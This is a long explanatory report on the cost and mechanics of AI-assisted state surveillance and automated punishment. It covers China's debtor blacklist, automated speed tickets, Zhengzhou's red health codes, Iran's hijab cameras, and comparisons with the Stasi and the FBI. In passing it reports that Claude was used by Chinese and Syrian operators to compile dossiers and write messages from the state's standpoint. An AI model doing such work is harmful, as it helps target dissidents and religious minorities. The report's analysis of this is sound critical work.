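Here N is the number of people, T is the number of tokens per person per day, and P is the price per token. If a model processes 20,000 tokens a day for each of one million people, it processes 20 billion tokens a day. At $0.10 per million tokens, that costs $2,000 a day, or $730,000 a year.

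A person reading 250 words a minute would take an hour to read 20,000 tokens, or about 15,000 English words. Reading that much every day for each of a million people would take 125,000 staff working eight hours a day, every day of the year.

The $0.10 price is an assumption, but actual prices are close to it. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash has cost $0.15 per million input tokens since 10 September 2026, and $0.30 at peak times, according to Yotta Labs' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash Pricing* (2026). Companies that host DeepSeek's open models can charge less. Doubleword's *DeepSeek V4-Flash 0731* lists an older version at $0.05 for jobs that can wait overnight.

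| Price per million input tokens | Annual cost for one million people |
|---|---|
| $0.05 (older model, overnight) | $365,000 |
| $0.10 (assumed) | $730,000 |
| $0.15 (V4.1 Flash, off-peak) | $1,095,000 |
| $0.30 (V4.1 Flash, peak) | $2,190,000 |

The model's answers cost extra, at $0.60 per million tokens off-peak. A daily note of 500 tokens on each person would add about $110,000 a year. If the model reasoned at length and wrote 5,000 tokens per person a day, the answers would cost as much as the reading.

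At the off-peak price, reading costs about $1.10 per person per year, or roughly $1.5 billion for China's 1.4 billion people. Reading for Yinchuan's 2.9 million residents would cost about $3 million a year, compared with the $43 million price of the city's police data platform. The formula leaves out the cost of collecting and storing the data, which may well be larger. A government that runs an open model itself pays for chips and electricity instead of the listed price.

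*Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026) proposes that AI developers track the mass analysis of people's data as a risk, as they already do with cyberattacks and bioweapons. There is a good case for doing so because such analysis costs so little.

Video costs far more to process than text. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The most important question nobody’s asking about AI*, estimated that having a model process the footage from every security camera in the United States would cost about $30 billion a year. He assumed 100 million cameras, one frame every ten seconds, 1,000 tokens per frame and $0.10 per million tokens. On these assumptions, one camera produces as many tokens as 432 people in the earlier example.

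At DeepSeek's off-peak price, Patel's total rises to about $47 billion. His number of cameras may be too high, since the court brief by AI company employees put the number at about 70 million in 2018. With 70 million cameras, the total falls to $33 billion. Sampling one frame every ten seconds would also miss many brief events, such as one person handing an envelope to another.

Patel expects the cost of a given level of AI ability to fall tenfold each year, which would reduce his estimate to $3 billion in 2027 and $300 million in 2028. But prices sometimes rise. APIYI (2026) reported that DeepSeek raised the off-peak input price of its earlier Flash model from $0.14 to $0.22 in August. *DeepSeek v4.1 Flash is here with a new price* records the cut to $0.15 in September. The new model is more capable, so users got more for their money, but those who switched to each new version paid slightly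 more than before the August rise. Even if Patel's forecast is several years too early, most governments can already afford to process text.

### Where the analysis goes wrong

Language models sometimes invent facts. Doubleword reports that the older DeepSeek model answered only 36 per cent of questions correctly in a test of factual knowledge. The test measures what a model knows unaided, and a model should make fewer mistakes when summarising a document it has been given. But it can still fill a gap with a plausible guess, such as an employer for a man whose job no record mentions, and the guess then looks like any other entry in his dossier.

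Irony and code words cause a different kind of error. If a farmer writes "Another triumph for our wise officials" after a flood destroys his crops, a model given only a small batch of posts, with no mention of the flood, may record him as a supporter. Widely used code words are less of a problem because a model can learn them from its training text. Chinese internet users, for example, have long written "May 35th" for 4 June, the date of the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. A code word that five friends agreed on last week would not be in the training text, although the model may detect that they are using the word strangely.

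Summaries can also make evidence sound more certain than it is. "A neighbour thinks he may have been at the meeting" can become "He attended the meeting", and a supervisor who reads only the summary cannot tell that the original was uncertain. The account linked to S2T asked the model to rate its confidence in each judgement about a person's politics, but nobody can tell whether such ratings are reliable without comparing a sample of the judgements with people's real opinions, which some people have good reason to hide.

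The operator in the Syrian case tried to catch mistakes by having Claude play an Arabic-speaking expert and review the messages it had helped to write. This can catch slips, but a model that misunderstands a dialect phrase when writing it will often misunderstand it again when checking.

Some of the distortion comes from the officials. The religious affairs operator told Claude to adopt "China's standpoint" and to call Falun Gong an "evil cult", the state's label for it. The state security bureau's briefings described major human rights organisations as hostile forces. A more accurate model would produce the same result, as with the list of forbidden files in Urumqi. A senior official who reads such a briefing may mistake what the state already believed for new evidence.

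Camera analysis has also failed in practice. 404 Media's *Larry Ellison’s AI-Powered Surveillance Dystopia Is Already Here* reports that AI weapon detectors in American schools mistook notebooks for weapons and missed real ones. Current vision models are newer and less specialised than those scanners and may do better, but they would have far more chances to make mistakes in a national camera network.

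Even accurate analysis can produce more leads than officers can follow up. Suppose a model reads the messages of a million people and flags one person in a thousand each day, producing 1,000 leads a day. If each lead takes two hours to check, the police need 250 officers working eight-hour days. At an assumed $20,000 a year each, they cost $5 million a year, more than four times as much as having the model read the messages.

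The religious affairs desk would have had far less time for each case. If one operator produced 2,000 investigations a month over 20 eight-hour days, they would have less than five minutes for each. That is enough to skim a dossier, but not to confirm that the people and events in it are real. A government can avoid paying for proper checks by acting directly on what the model writes, but it will then punish some people for the model's mistakes.

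## How a rating or a flag becomes a punishment

A court decides who goes on China's judgment defaulter list, but much of the punishment that follows is automatic. When someone on the list tries to buy a plane ticket, the seller checks the buyer's identity document against the list and refuses the sale. No judge or police officer has to look at the case again.

### From court order to blocked ticket

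The process starts when someone loses a lawsuit and does not obey the judgment. Under the rules summarised in China Justice Observer's *7 Tips on the List of Dishonest Judgment Debtors in Chinese Courts* (2018), a debtor who fails to pay goes on the list only if they have also acted dishonestly, for example by hiding assets.

The court publishes the debtor's name and a partly obscured identity number online. According to China Justice Observer, the court's system also sends the entry automatically to government departments, banks and other companies. The Supreme People's Court began sharing the list with eight other authorities in 2014, according to China Daily's *Pressure builds for court losers to obey verdicts*. It has since added many more.

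Joint punishment then needs no new decision about the debtor. Airlines and railways refuse to sell the debtor tickets, and company registries refuse to record the debtor as an executive. China Justice Observer's *How Does China's System of Dishonest Judgment Debtors Operate?* (2019) reports that by July 2018 Chongqing's registry had blocked such appointments 17,282 times, and 2,400 companies could not bid for public contracts because they were on the list.

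The travel ban can get a debtor to pay within hours. China Daily's *Court blacklist derails debt defaulters* (2016) describes a debtor named Liang who learned she was on the blacklist while trying to get home. She said she had almost forgotten the case, which had lasted five years. One of her employees deposited 400,000 yuan with the court later that day, and the court then removed her name.

Other agencies may keep their copies of the entry after the court deletes its own. In 2016 the central bank's branch in Jiangsu province handled nine objections to credit records, mostly about debts the applicants had already paid. The courts had taken these people off the list, but their credit records still showed the default. Such objections took an average of 35 days to resolve.

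Some courts have also put pressure on debtors' families. In July 2018 a court in Hengshui, in Hebei province, told seven private schools not to admit the children of listed debtors. The threat punished children for their parents' debts, but it apparently worked. According to a Chinese news headline cited by China Justice Observer, 23 people then repaid more than 1.4 million yuan.

The legal scholar Ding (2023), in *"Moral Conviction" plus "Joint Sanctions"*, argues that the courts use the list of defaulters to make up for their own failure to enforce judgments. The list adds to the ordinary legal penalties, so it is likely to punish debtors twice. Ding wants China to abolish joint punishment of defaulters, both for this reason and because of doubts about its legality.

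### What the courts' figures count

The Supreme People's Court has published totals for entries on the list, people who complied, and tickets refused. Someone with three unpaid judgments can account for three entries, and someone who tries to book a flight ten times can account for ten refusals, but news reports often treat all three totals as numbers of people.

The table's figures come from the reports above, China Daily (2018), a July 2018 interview in China Daily and Xinhua's *Chinese courts blacklist over 14.5 mln defaulters* (2019). All are running totals since October 2013.

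| Date | Entries | People who complied | Plane tickets refused | Train tickets refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | – | 580,000 | – | – |
| End of 2017 | 9.59 million | – | – | – |
| March 2018 | 9.96 million | 2.22 million | 10.15 million | 3.91 million |
| May 2018 | 10.59 million | 2.46 million | 11.22 million | 4.27 million |
| July 2018 | – | 2.8 million | – | – |
| July 2019 | 14.5 million | – | 27.3 million | Nearly 6 million |

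The number of refused plane tickets more than doubled between May 2018 and July 2019, while the number of entries on the debtor list rose by 37 per cent. More ticket sellers may have started to check the list, or the same debtors may have tried to buy tickets more often, but it is impossible to tell which from the totals.

The list stopped growing in 2024. China Daily's *China sees first decline in noncompliance with court rulings in a decade* (2025) reported that more people were getting off the list by obeying judgments than courts were adding. In the first half of 2025 courts made 1.033 million new entries, 2.46 per cent fewer than a year earlier, and 1.116 million people restored their credit, according to GMT8 Press' *Supreme Court* (2025). Zhu's *2026 Supreme People's Court Work Report* (2026), which summarises the court's annual report for 2025, gives a fall of 5.2 per cent for the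 year. This is probably a fall in new entries, because the list has millions of names and shrank by only about 83,000 in the first half of the year, much less than 5 per cent.

A court official, Shao Changmao, called the decline a sign that the courts' measures were working. The shorter list does not show that people had become more obedient, because more winners of lawsuits needed a court's help to get what they were owed. New enforcement cases rose by 13.6 per cent in the first half of 2025, to 5.3 million. Courts made about 19 new entries for every 100 of these cases, down from about 23 a year earlier. They may have collected more money before listing anyone, or become more reluctant to list people.

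### How much compliance the list caused

The 2.46 million people who had complied by May 2018 equal 23 per cent of the 10.59 million entries, but that percentage doesn't measure how often the list works. It compares people with entries, and it includes debtors who would have paid without being listed.

Courts were also using other methods on the same debtors. By December 2017 they had used their online search system to freeze 173.5 billion yuan and find 27 million vehicles. The authorities also detained 155,000 defaulters that year. A debtor who pays after a court freezes his savings may be responding to the freeze rather than to the ban on flying.

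To measure the list's effect, a researcher would need to compare listed debtors with similar debtors who were not listed. If 23 of every 100 listed debtors paid within a year, and 15 of every 100 similar unlisted debtors did, the list would have caused 8 of the 23 payments, or about a third. The court's published figures do not include this comparison.

Liang's case is good evidence that the list can make someone pay, because she had ignored the debt for years and settled it on the day she was stranded. But she had the money and needed to travel. The list probably causes many payments, but fewer than the court's totals suggest.

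### How Gu kept travelling

A debtor named Gu, from Chongchuan in Jiangsu province, made 25 trips abroad while under court restrictions. Cao (2026), in *Courts crack down on noncompliance with rulings*, reports that he illegally bought plane and high-speed train tickets and visited countries including the United Arab Emirates and Singapore. He spent 300,000 yuan in all, some of it at expensive massage parlours and on donations to video game streamers.

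Gu's bank account was frozen, so he linked his parents-in-law's bank cards to his WeChat payment account. He made more than 100 transfers of over 10,000 yuan each, or more than a million yuan in total. A check of the names on the cards would have shown two people with no court case against them. Cao does not explain how Gu bought his tickets, but the bans evidently failed to stop him at least 25 times.

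Gu was eventually convicted of refusing to obey a judgment, which is rare. Chinese courts convicted 4,461 people of this in 2025, or about one for every 460 new entries, assuming they added as many names in the second half of the year as in the first. The courts now work with more than ten agencies to find hidden assets, and in 2025 they set up a single online platform for these searches. This should make it harder for debtors to use a relative's bank card, although the searches would have to include people who are not debtors.

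### Probability and severity

Economists often describe deterrence with a simple formula:

expected punishment = p × S

Someone who weighs only the gain from breaking a rule against the expected punishment will break it if the gain exceeds p × S, where p is the probability that a breach leads to punishment and S is the severity of the punishment. This is the earlier condition for obeying a surveillance state, but it leaves out the risk that people who obey are punished anyway.

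Suppose a commuter saves $3 worth of time per trip by speeding. Police catch one speeding trip in 100 and the fine is $100, so fines average $1 per trip and speeding is worth it. The table shows how this changes with the fine and the chance of being caught. The last column assumes the commuter speeds on all 400 trips in a year.

| Chance of a fine | Fine | Expected cost per trip | Expected cost per year |
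|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100 | $1 | $400 |
| 1% | $400 | $4 | $1,600 |
| 4% | $100 | $4 | $1,600 |
| 50% | $100 | $50 | $20,000 |
| 50% | $8 | $4 | $1,600 |

A government that relies on officers can raise the fine cheaply, but it has to pay more officers to catch more drivers. Cameras make it much cheaper to raise the chance of catching a speeder. With cameras that catch half of all speeding trips, an $8 fine deters this commuter as much as a $400 fine did before. If the government installs the cameras and leaves the fine at $100, a habitual speeder could owe $20,000 a year under a law that legislators expected to cost such a driver a few hundred dollars.

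The formula treats a rare large fine and a frequent small one as equal, but drivers may respond to them differently. Someone who has never been fined can easily treat a 1 per cent chance of a fine as zero. *Speed Limit* (2023), a study of drivers' actual speeds, found widespread and often large violations and suggested that more enforcement might work better than higher penalties alone. It based that suggestion on how people drove and did not test the two policies.

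### When programmers enforced a speed limit

A camera can raise the probability of punishment only after someone has written a program that decides what counts as a breach. Lisa Shay and three colleagues tested how much this decision matters in *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013). They recorded a car's speed during an hour-long commute and gave the data and the speed limits to 52 programmers, who each worked alone on software to issue tickets.

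The programmers were computer science students at West Point, the American military academy, and had two weeks. Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) reports that one group had to follow the letter of the law, while others received a specification that a lawyer and a computer scientist had checked.

The programs issued very different numbers of tickets for the same drive. Some issued none, and others issued one for every sensor reading above the limit, according to Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?*. A later article, *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015), puts the possible total at over 500 tickets for one hour's driving. At $100 a ticket, the driver would owe more than $50,000.

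The law did not specify whether continuous speeding was one offence or many. Suppose a car is 3 miles per hour over the limit for ten minutes and its sensor records the speed every second. A program that tickets each reading issues 600 tickets. A program that treats the ten minutes as one offence issues one ticket, and one that allows drivers an extra 5 miles per hour issues none. An officer with a speed gun usually measures the car only once, so the question does not arise.

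The data also showed the car exceeding the speed limit on hills when its cruise control was set exactly to the limit, so a driver trying to obey could still get a ticket. When the researchers asked the programmers whether they would drive on roads policed by their own software, they said no, except for one who said she would if she could secretly exempt herself, according to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013).

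The students in 2013 had little legal training, but a recent experiment with language models suggests that greater skill does not eliminate disagreement. Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, had nine leading models turn ten provisions of European Union law into logical rules, then used software to search for cases in which two versions of the same provision gave different answers.

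Versions with very similar structures still gave different results in many cases. The models split evenly on whether the EU's AI Act prohibits police from using AI to sort people by race from their biometric data, and legal commentators disagree too. These provisions are much harder to interpret than a speed limit. But when a government adopts one version, it settles a disputed legal question in software, possibly without anyone noticing the dispute.

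### Red codes in Zhengzhou

During the pandemic, people in China had to show a health code on their phones to use public transport and enter many buildings. A green code let them through. Officials were supposed to give a red code only to people who had the virus or had been in close contact with someone who did.

In June 2022, customers of several rural banks in Henan province could not withdraw their savings after a suspected fraud. Some travelled to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to protest. Chang and Luo (2022), in *Protesters in China accuse city officials of abusing its COVID passport app*, reported that the protesters' codes on the app turned from green to red when they scanned in at the main railway station, so they could no longer move around freely.

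An official investigation found that 1,317 depositors had received red codes. According to Sixth Tone, 446 of them were already in the city, which leaves 871 elsewhere. The political scientist Thornton notes that some were as far away as Shandong and Liaoning provinces. Officials could restrict these people without knowing which train they planned to take or sending anyone to meet them.

The officials did not need AI for this, only a list of the banks' customers and access to the health code system. The hardest part was already done, because the government had spent two years getting people to scan a code at every door. Station staff and shopkeepers who turned away a person with a red code did not need to know about the banks, and most would have thought they were preventing infection.

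The method was also easy to expose. It marked hundreds of people as infectious at once, though they had nothing in common except their bank, and they complained online. Zhengzhou's authorities punished five people, four of them officials, for changing the codes for reasons unrelated to the epidemic, according to China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal*. Three weeks later, some depositors' codes turned red again. Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code* (2022) reports that many turned green as soon as their owners called a city hotline.

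The red codes kept many people away, but the local authorities still used ordinary violence against depositors who managed to protest. Thornton describes local police and men in white shirts beating them, and dozens went to hospital.

### Cameras and text messages in Iran

Iranian law requires women to cover their hair in public. Many stopped doing so after Mahsa Amini, who had been arrested over her clothing, died in police custody in September 2022 and protests spread across the country. In April 2023 the police announced that cameras in public places would identify unveiled women, who would then receive warnings by text message (Reuters' *Iran installs cameras in public places to identify, penalise unveiled women* (2023)).

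Cars were an easy target because number plates identify their owners. Amnesty International reported that, according to Iranian officials, police sent almost a million warning texts in two months to women whom cameras had recorded without a headscarf in their cars. A senior police official said that police would send a warning for the first offence and impound the car for the second. A man could therefore have his car impounded because of what his sister wore in it.

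The texts later reached pedestrians. NIAC's *SMS Hijab Policing Escalates in Iran* quotes a standard message telling the recipient that she had appeared in Tehran without observing the dress code. The messages came from a state body for promoting virtue, which would not explain how it had obtained the phone numbers. Some car owners received a friendlier text acknowledging six months without a repeat offence.

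Easy detection did not make Iran's hijab law enforceable. By 2025 the authorities hesitated to arrest large numbers of women because they feared another uprising, and relied more on texts and fines, according to the Stimson Center. One journalist told its researcher, "There are just too many of them." After the war with Israel in June 2025, even the texts stopped and the morality police disappeared from the streets (DW's *Iranian women unveiled* (2025)).

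The deterrence formula can account for this if we split p in two. Let q be the chance that the state identifies a woman who breaks the rule, and r the chance that officials then punish her, so that p = q × r. If cameras identify half of all unveiled women but officials punish only 2 per cent of those identified, p is 1 per cent. A patrol that sees one unveiled woman in 100 and always punishes her produces the same p. The cameras raised q, but r depended on police time, court time and what the government thought it could get away with.

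Since then the government has both relaxed and tightened enforcement. During this year's conflict with the United States, women without headscarves often appeared at pro-government rallies and in state media, according to *Iranian women defy efforts by hardliners to enforce wearing of hijab* (Karimi and Lister, 2026). Over the summer, officials began closing businesses that served unveiled women, including at least seven cafés and restaurants in Tehran on 19 July and ten cafés in South Khorasan province. Cafés are easier to punish than their customers because there are fewer of them and their owners have businesses to lose. The threat of closure gives owners a reason to enforce the rule at the door.

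In August, Tehran set up a court for "moral security", and The Jerusalem Post's *Iran tightens monitoring of hijab compliance, social media in Tehran court* cites BBC Persian on the return of the morality police. The head of the judiciary has also demanded a crackdown (The Jerusalem Post's *Iranian judiciary cracks down on hijab compliance*). But AP's *Iran hesitates to clamp down on defiance of headscarf rules as war* (2026) reported in mid-September that more women in Tehran were going without headscarves and that the authorities had eased enforcement to keep the peace. Kaviani, in *Where Did Iran's Hijab Police Go?*, also says that uncovered hair is commonplace, though the change is uneven. The law is still in force, and a government willing to risk unrest could quickly start sending the texts again.

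### Should a state enforce every rule every time?

Legal scholars use the term "perfect enforcement" for the use of technology to catch and punish every breach of a rule. Its defenders have two good arguments. It treats people equally, since a camera gives the mayor and the cleaner the same ticket, while an officer may let a friend off. It also deters more breaches by raising the chance of being caught, so the state could lower the penalties.

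Hartzog and colleagues accept both advantages but still oppose it. They object mainly that legislators wrote existing laws assuming that people would enforce them, slowly and with some leniency. Programmers have to make every decision in advance, and nobody can foresee every case. Someone who speeds to get a dying passenger to hospital may have a legal defence, but a speed sensor can't detect the emergency.

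A supporter of automation could reply that the state should write the leniency into the program, with a margin for hills and an appeal for emergencies. This works for leniency that people can describe beforehand. It also makes the margin public, so every driver gets it. An appeal can handle many of the other cases if it is quick. Harry Surden, a law professor who moderated the discussion of the speeding experiment, drew this lesson from automatic copyright takedowns online, where he thought appealing should be as easy as removing a video.

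An appeal helps less when the system prevents an act instead of punishing it. A driver rushing to the hospital can break the speed limit and contest the ticket later, but a listed debtor whose mother is dying in another city cannot board the plane at all. Hartzog considers perfect prevention even more problematic than perfect enforcement because it removes the choice to obey as well as the choice to disobey.

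That choice also matters when the law is unjust. Hartzog and colleagues cite Thoreau, Gandhi and Martin Luther King, whose movements depended on people being able to break laws they thought wrong. In Iran, if the police had been able to stop every woman who left home without a headscarf in 2022, uncovered hair could not have become common enough to make them hesitate. The argument is much weaker for laws against assault, which almost everyone wants the state to enforce whenever it can. The desirable level of enforcement therefore depends on the law and on whether people have another way to change it.

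People may not want a rule enforced entirely by machine, even when the rule is precise and fair. *Inside Baseball* (Wang, Kamino and colleagues, 2026) examines Major League Baseball's seven-year effort to automate the strike zone, the area over home plate that a pitch must cross to count as a strike. The league eventually programmed a zone that differed from the one in its rulebook. In its 2024 survey, 8 per cent of players and coaches wanted the machine to make every call, while 54 per cent preferred a human umpire whose calls teams could challenge and have checked by the machine. Baseball players take part willingly, so the survey is weak evidence of how citizens view the police. The case does show that an automatic system can check human decisions instead of replacing them.

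Hartzog and colleagues propose that whenever a state automates one stage of enforcement, it should preserve human judgement and inefficiency at another, to keep some leniency. For example, if cameras detect offences, people should review the results. In a country with independent courts, this could protect people from absurd punishments.

The same arrangement can be dangerous under a government that wants to punish its critics. If cameras record everyone's minor offences and officials choose which ones to pursue, they can always find a lawful reason to punish someone they have singled out. A journalist and her neighbour might both jaywalk every day, and only the journalist would be fined. Officials in Zhengzhou had this kind of discretion, because everyone had to scan the codes and the officials could decide whose turned red.

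Equal enforcement would take this power away, because officials could not punish the journalist without also fining her neighbour, the police chief and themselves. This is probably the best argument for perfect enforcement, but it is also a reason to doubt that a repressive government would adopt it. Such a government gains more by automating detection and letting officials decide whom to punish.

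## AI compared with files, informants and police

Police forces recorded people's conduct and chose whom to punish long before AI, but they needed large staffs to do it. Their methods were limited by factors such as the time it took to read a file and whether neighbours were willing to inform. Whether AI makes control more intensive depends largely on which of those limits it removes.

### The Stasi's officers, informants and cards

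The Stasi, East Germany's Ministry for State Security, opened letters, listened to phone calls, secretly searched homes and harassed dissidents. According to the Stasi Records Archive, it had 91,015 full-time employees in 1988 and 189,000 unofficial collaborators, informants who reported to officers under false names. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) gives the country's population as 16 million, so there was one full-time employee for every 176 inhabitants and one informant for every 85.

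Henry Thomson's study of communist secret police, *Watching the Watchers*, puts the force at 0.6 officers per 1,000 citizens in the early 1950s, the lowest rate among six communist states in the region. By 1988 the rate was 5.7 per 1,000.

The full-time staff of 91,000 was too small for the total surveillance of East German society that the archive describes. If watching one person around the clock took a team of five, the entire staff could have watched about 18,000 people, or one inhabitant in 880, with nobody left to open letters or meet informants.

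The officers recorded what they learned in files. The Stasi Records Archive's *About the Archives* lists 111 kilometres of surviving records, including about 41 million index cards. The cards came from about 5,700 separate indexes, because many units kept their own. The central indexes covered real names, cases and aliases. An officer who knew a man's name could look him up, but he could not use the cards to find which teachers had complained about food shortages that month unless a colleague had already indexed such complaints.

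Reading the Stasi's files was a smaller problem than their volume suggests. If a metre of shelf holds 10,000 pages of 300 words each, about 12,000 people, roughly one in seven of the Stasi's staff, could read the whole archive in a working year at 250 words a minute. But they would have to start again for each new question. Once someone had scanned the pages, a cheap language model could read them all for about $67,000 at 2026 prices, so an agency could afford to ask a new question every day.

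### The FBI's files

The FBI used similar methods in the United States with far fewer informants per inhabitant. The Church Committee's Senate report, *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976), found more than 500,000 domestic intelligence files at FBI headquarters. The bureau opened 65,000 of them in 1972. Clerks found people in the files through an alphabetical card index, which the FBI called its primary information retrieval system.

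Much of the material came from paid informants. According to the Church Committee's *Supplementary Detailed Staff Reports on Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976), the FBI used informants in 85 per cent of the domestic intelligence investigations that government auditors studied, and electronic surveillance in 5 per cent. In June 1975 the FBI had just over 1,500 domestic intelligence informants, about one for every 144,000 Americans. An earlier programme in poor city neighbourhoods had more than 7,000 at its height.

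Informants had their own motives. Mary Jo Cook, whom the FBI paid to join a group of Vietnam veterans opposed to the war, testified that she saw part of her job as protecting the veterans from manipulation. Her reports, like those of other informants, covered lawful activity as well as crime, and FBI officials admitted that this produced "too much information".

The bureau's worst problem was that officials chose to ignore relevant information they already had, and faster reading would not have solved that. The bureau investigated the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, for more than 25 years over possible Communist links, although a report in the first year had found that the group tended to avoid Communist activities. When a field office concluded that an adviser to Martin Luther King was not a Communist sympathiser, headquarters ordered it to keep investigating him because nothing showed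 that he was anti-Communist.

Computers were already making retrieval easier. Between 1953 and 1973 the CIA opened nearly 250,000 letters and built a computerised index of almost 1.5 million names. The index could show which letters mentioned a person, but an analyst still had to read them to learn their contents.

### China's personnel files and household registration

In China, a paper file called the *dang'an* could determine where someone worked. It is a permanent record of a person's performance and attitudes that starts at school and continues into employment. It contains school reports, appraisals by supervisors and colleagues, any criminal penalties and the person's political history. Adults have two copies, one held by the organisation that supervises their workplace and one by the police, and they rarely see either.

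The *hukou*, or household registration, ties each household to a place. Local governments use it to decide who can attend schools and receive other services there.

These records gave officials power over people without much spying, because the offices that kept the records also controlled things people needed. Under Mao, the state assigned jobs to city residents, who could not move to another employer without their file. Their work unit also had to approve their marriages. A supervisor's hostile remark in the file could therefore keep someone from being promoted years later, even if the secret police were never involved.

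The dang'an files had weaknesses too. Officials made false entries to settle scores or do favours, and people who never saw their files could not correct them. Millions of farmers never had a file. The dang'an also lost much of its power when private companies began hiring people without asking for it.

### China's informants and grid workers

Minxin Pei, a political scientist at Claremont McKenna College, estimated the size of China's informant network from local government yearbooks. He told China Leadership Monitor that the most common type of informant makes up 0.7 to 1.1 per cent of the population. Local Party organisations appear to recruit them. The police run another 560,000 "special intelligence personnel" and between 830,000 and 1.2 million "eyes and ears", according to Chinascope's summary of Pei's research.

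*Minxin Pei on China's Surveillance State* (Cheung, 2024), an interview, describes how the police use informants. About 10 per cent infiltrate criminal gangs, dissident groups or underground churches, 40 per cent watch places such as stations and shopping centres, and the rest pass on whatever they hear. These figures come from a police gazette in one province, Shaanxi, and may not apply elsewhere.

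Grid workers work openly and are paid. A typical grid has about 300 households, or 1,000 people. Workers patrol it, keep records on residents, check businesses, settle quarrels and report problems through a phone app. During the pandemic the authorities said that more than 4.5 million grid workers were enforcing quarantine rules, which implies several for each grid of that size. Monthly pay is usually between 2,000 and 4,000 yuan. If all 4.5 million worked full-time for 3,000 yuan, their wages would total 162 billion yuan a year, or roughly $23 billion.

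| Group | Number | Inhabitants for each one |
|---|---|---|
| Stasi full-time staff, 1988 | 91,015 | 176 |
| Stasi informants, late 1980s | 189,000 | 85 |
| FBI domestic intelligence informants, 1975 | 1,500 | 144,000 |
| China: informants run by local Party organisations | 9.8–15.4 million | 91–143 |
| China: informants run by the police | 1.4–1.8 million | 800–1,000 |
| China: uniformed police | About 2 million | 700 |
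| China: grid workers during the pandemic | 4.5 million | 310 |

China has nearly as many informants per person as East Germany had. Many of China's informants do very little, but no comparable figures exist for how active the Stasi's were.

### The argument that AI intensifies control

Several writers argue that AI removes the limits on these older methods. Their arguments rest on four premises:

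1. Watching people gets cheaper.
2. Software can read all the records a state collects, including those no official would have had time to open.
3. Punishment follows a breach faster.
4. Fewer people have to cooperate with the ruler.

If all four are true, a government can watch more people in more detail and punish more of them, sooner and with a smaller staff.

The legal scholar Matthew Tokson argues in *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance* (2025) that cameras, drones and software can give a government the deterrent power of a huge police force without having to pay as many officers. Business Today's *From living rooms to borders, Harari says algorithms are watching us everywhere* (2024) quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari's book *Nexus*: "In a world where humans monitored humans, privacy was the default." Harari thinks privacy could disappear completely when computers do the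 monitoring.

AI has made it cheaper to analyse surveillance data, which used to need people and now needs little more than computing time. It is less clear whether AI makes surveillance cheaper overall. Pei points out that face recognition cameras need constant cleaning to keep working, and that data networks often fail.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei warns that a powerful AI could read and make sense of all the world's electronic communications, then list everyone who disagrees with the government, even people who never expressed their disagreement. A state that can obtain ordinary messages can already afford to have models read them in bulk. Identifying unspoken disagreement is much more speculative. When dissent is rare, most such guesses could be wrong, and the police would have no statement to check them against.

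In *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged—and It Will Chill Social Progress* (Schneier on Security, July 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier predicts that people will learn of a violation and be fined immediately, instead of getting a ticket in the post weeks later. The article gives the example of Lao Duan, who lost his job, could not repay his loans and was blacklisted. When he visited Beijing, cameras recognised him at a junction, and a large screen displayed his face, name and identity number with a message calling him untrustworthy.

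China's bans on debtors buying plane tickets already take effect quickly, and they work because the airline's computer can block the purchase. Warning texts in Iran arrive just as quickly, but recipients can ignore them if no officer follows up.

Schneier also says that modern surveillance makes the FBI's index cards and East Germany's human network look archaic. He is right about the cards but less so about the informants, who could report a kitchen-table conversation that left no record for software to read.

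The table compares the methods on the five measures of intensity. Where no figures exist, the entries are rough judgements.

| Measure | Stasi | FBI files and informants | Dang'an and hukou | China's informants and grid workers | AI-assisted surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People observed | Many lightly, few closely | Over 500,000 headquarters files | Hukou covers most people; dang'an mainly students and urban employees | Most people lightly, about 1% closely | Anyone who passes a camera or leaves digital records |
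| Detail | Very high for targets | High for targets | Appraisals, penalties and family data | Home life and private talk, unevenly | Very high for messages and movements, low for unrecorded talk |
| Chance of punishment | Depended on officers | Few prosecutions, some covert harassment | High when people needed a job or permit | Depends on someone reporting | High for automatic bans, otherwise depends on officials |
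| Speed | Slow when officers had to build a case | Some investigations lasted decades | At the next job change or application | As fast as someone reports and an official acts | Seconds for automatic bans |
| Staff and money | One employee per 176 people | About $5,000 a year per informant in the 1976 budget | Clerks in existing offices | Millions of people, many unpaid | About $1 per person a year to read text, plus equipment and police |

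AI lets a government observe more people in more detail, and analyse the information at lower cost, than files, informants or police do. The chance of punishment still depends mostly on institutions that existed before AI. A government can also combine the methods, as China does, using software to search records and grid workers to visit people at home.

### Officials who shirk or lie

Rulers have long had trouble getting their own staff to do what they want. On paper, China's local governments run a network of some 15 million informants. Pei told WBUR's *Inside China's citizen spy network* (2024) that each delivers an average of 0.4 pieces of information, apparently per year. At that average, at least 60 per cent deliver nothing, and the share is higher if some informants deliver more than one piece. Pei puts the share who do not perform the role at about 60 per cent.

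At that rate, 15 million informants produce six million reports. Only about 3 per cent, or 180,000, concern people the state regards as enemies, which is one such report for every 83 informants. The rest describe public opinion and social problems such as unemployment and house prices.

Pei attributes the low output to how officials recruit informants. A taxi driver whose licence is due for renewal can hardly refuse when the police ask him to become an informant. He signs up but reports nothing, because he doesn't want to spy on his neighbours. Students can have better reasons to cooperate, since informing may bring Party membership or a place on a good graduate course.

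Full-time officials also cut corners. One official said that IJOP staff skimped on checks, which spared some people an investigation, but filled their arrest quotas with harmless people. When staff shirk, they may therefore reduce repression or just make it more careless.

Officials also keep bad news from their superiors. Pei thinks Xi Jinping did not know how angry people had become about the COVID lockdowns in 2022, because those around him did not want to tell him. Most of the informants' reports concern public opinion, so the network was designed to detect this kind of anger. Pei's account suggests that officials had the information but did not pass it on to Xi, though outsiders cannot see what he received.

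### How Meritown and IJOP grade their own staff

Some control systems try to solve this problem by rating the officials too. Meritown ties its employees' promotions to bonus points. Human Rights Watch found that IJOP's app scores officials on how well they carry out their tasks and lets supervisors monitor their performance.

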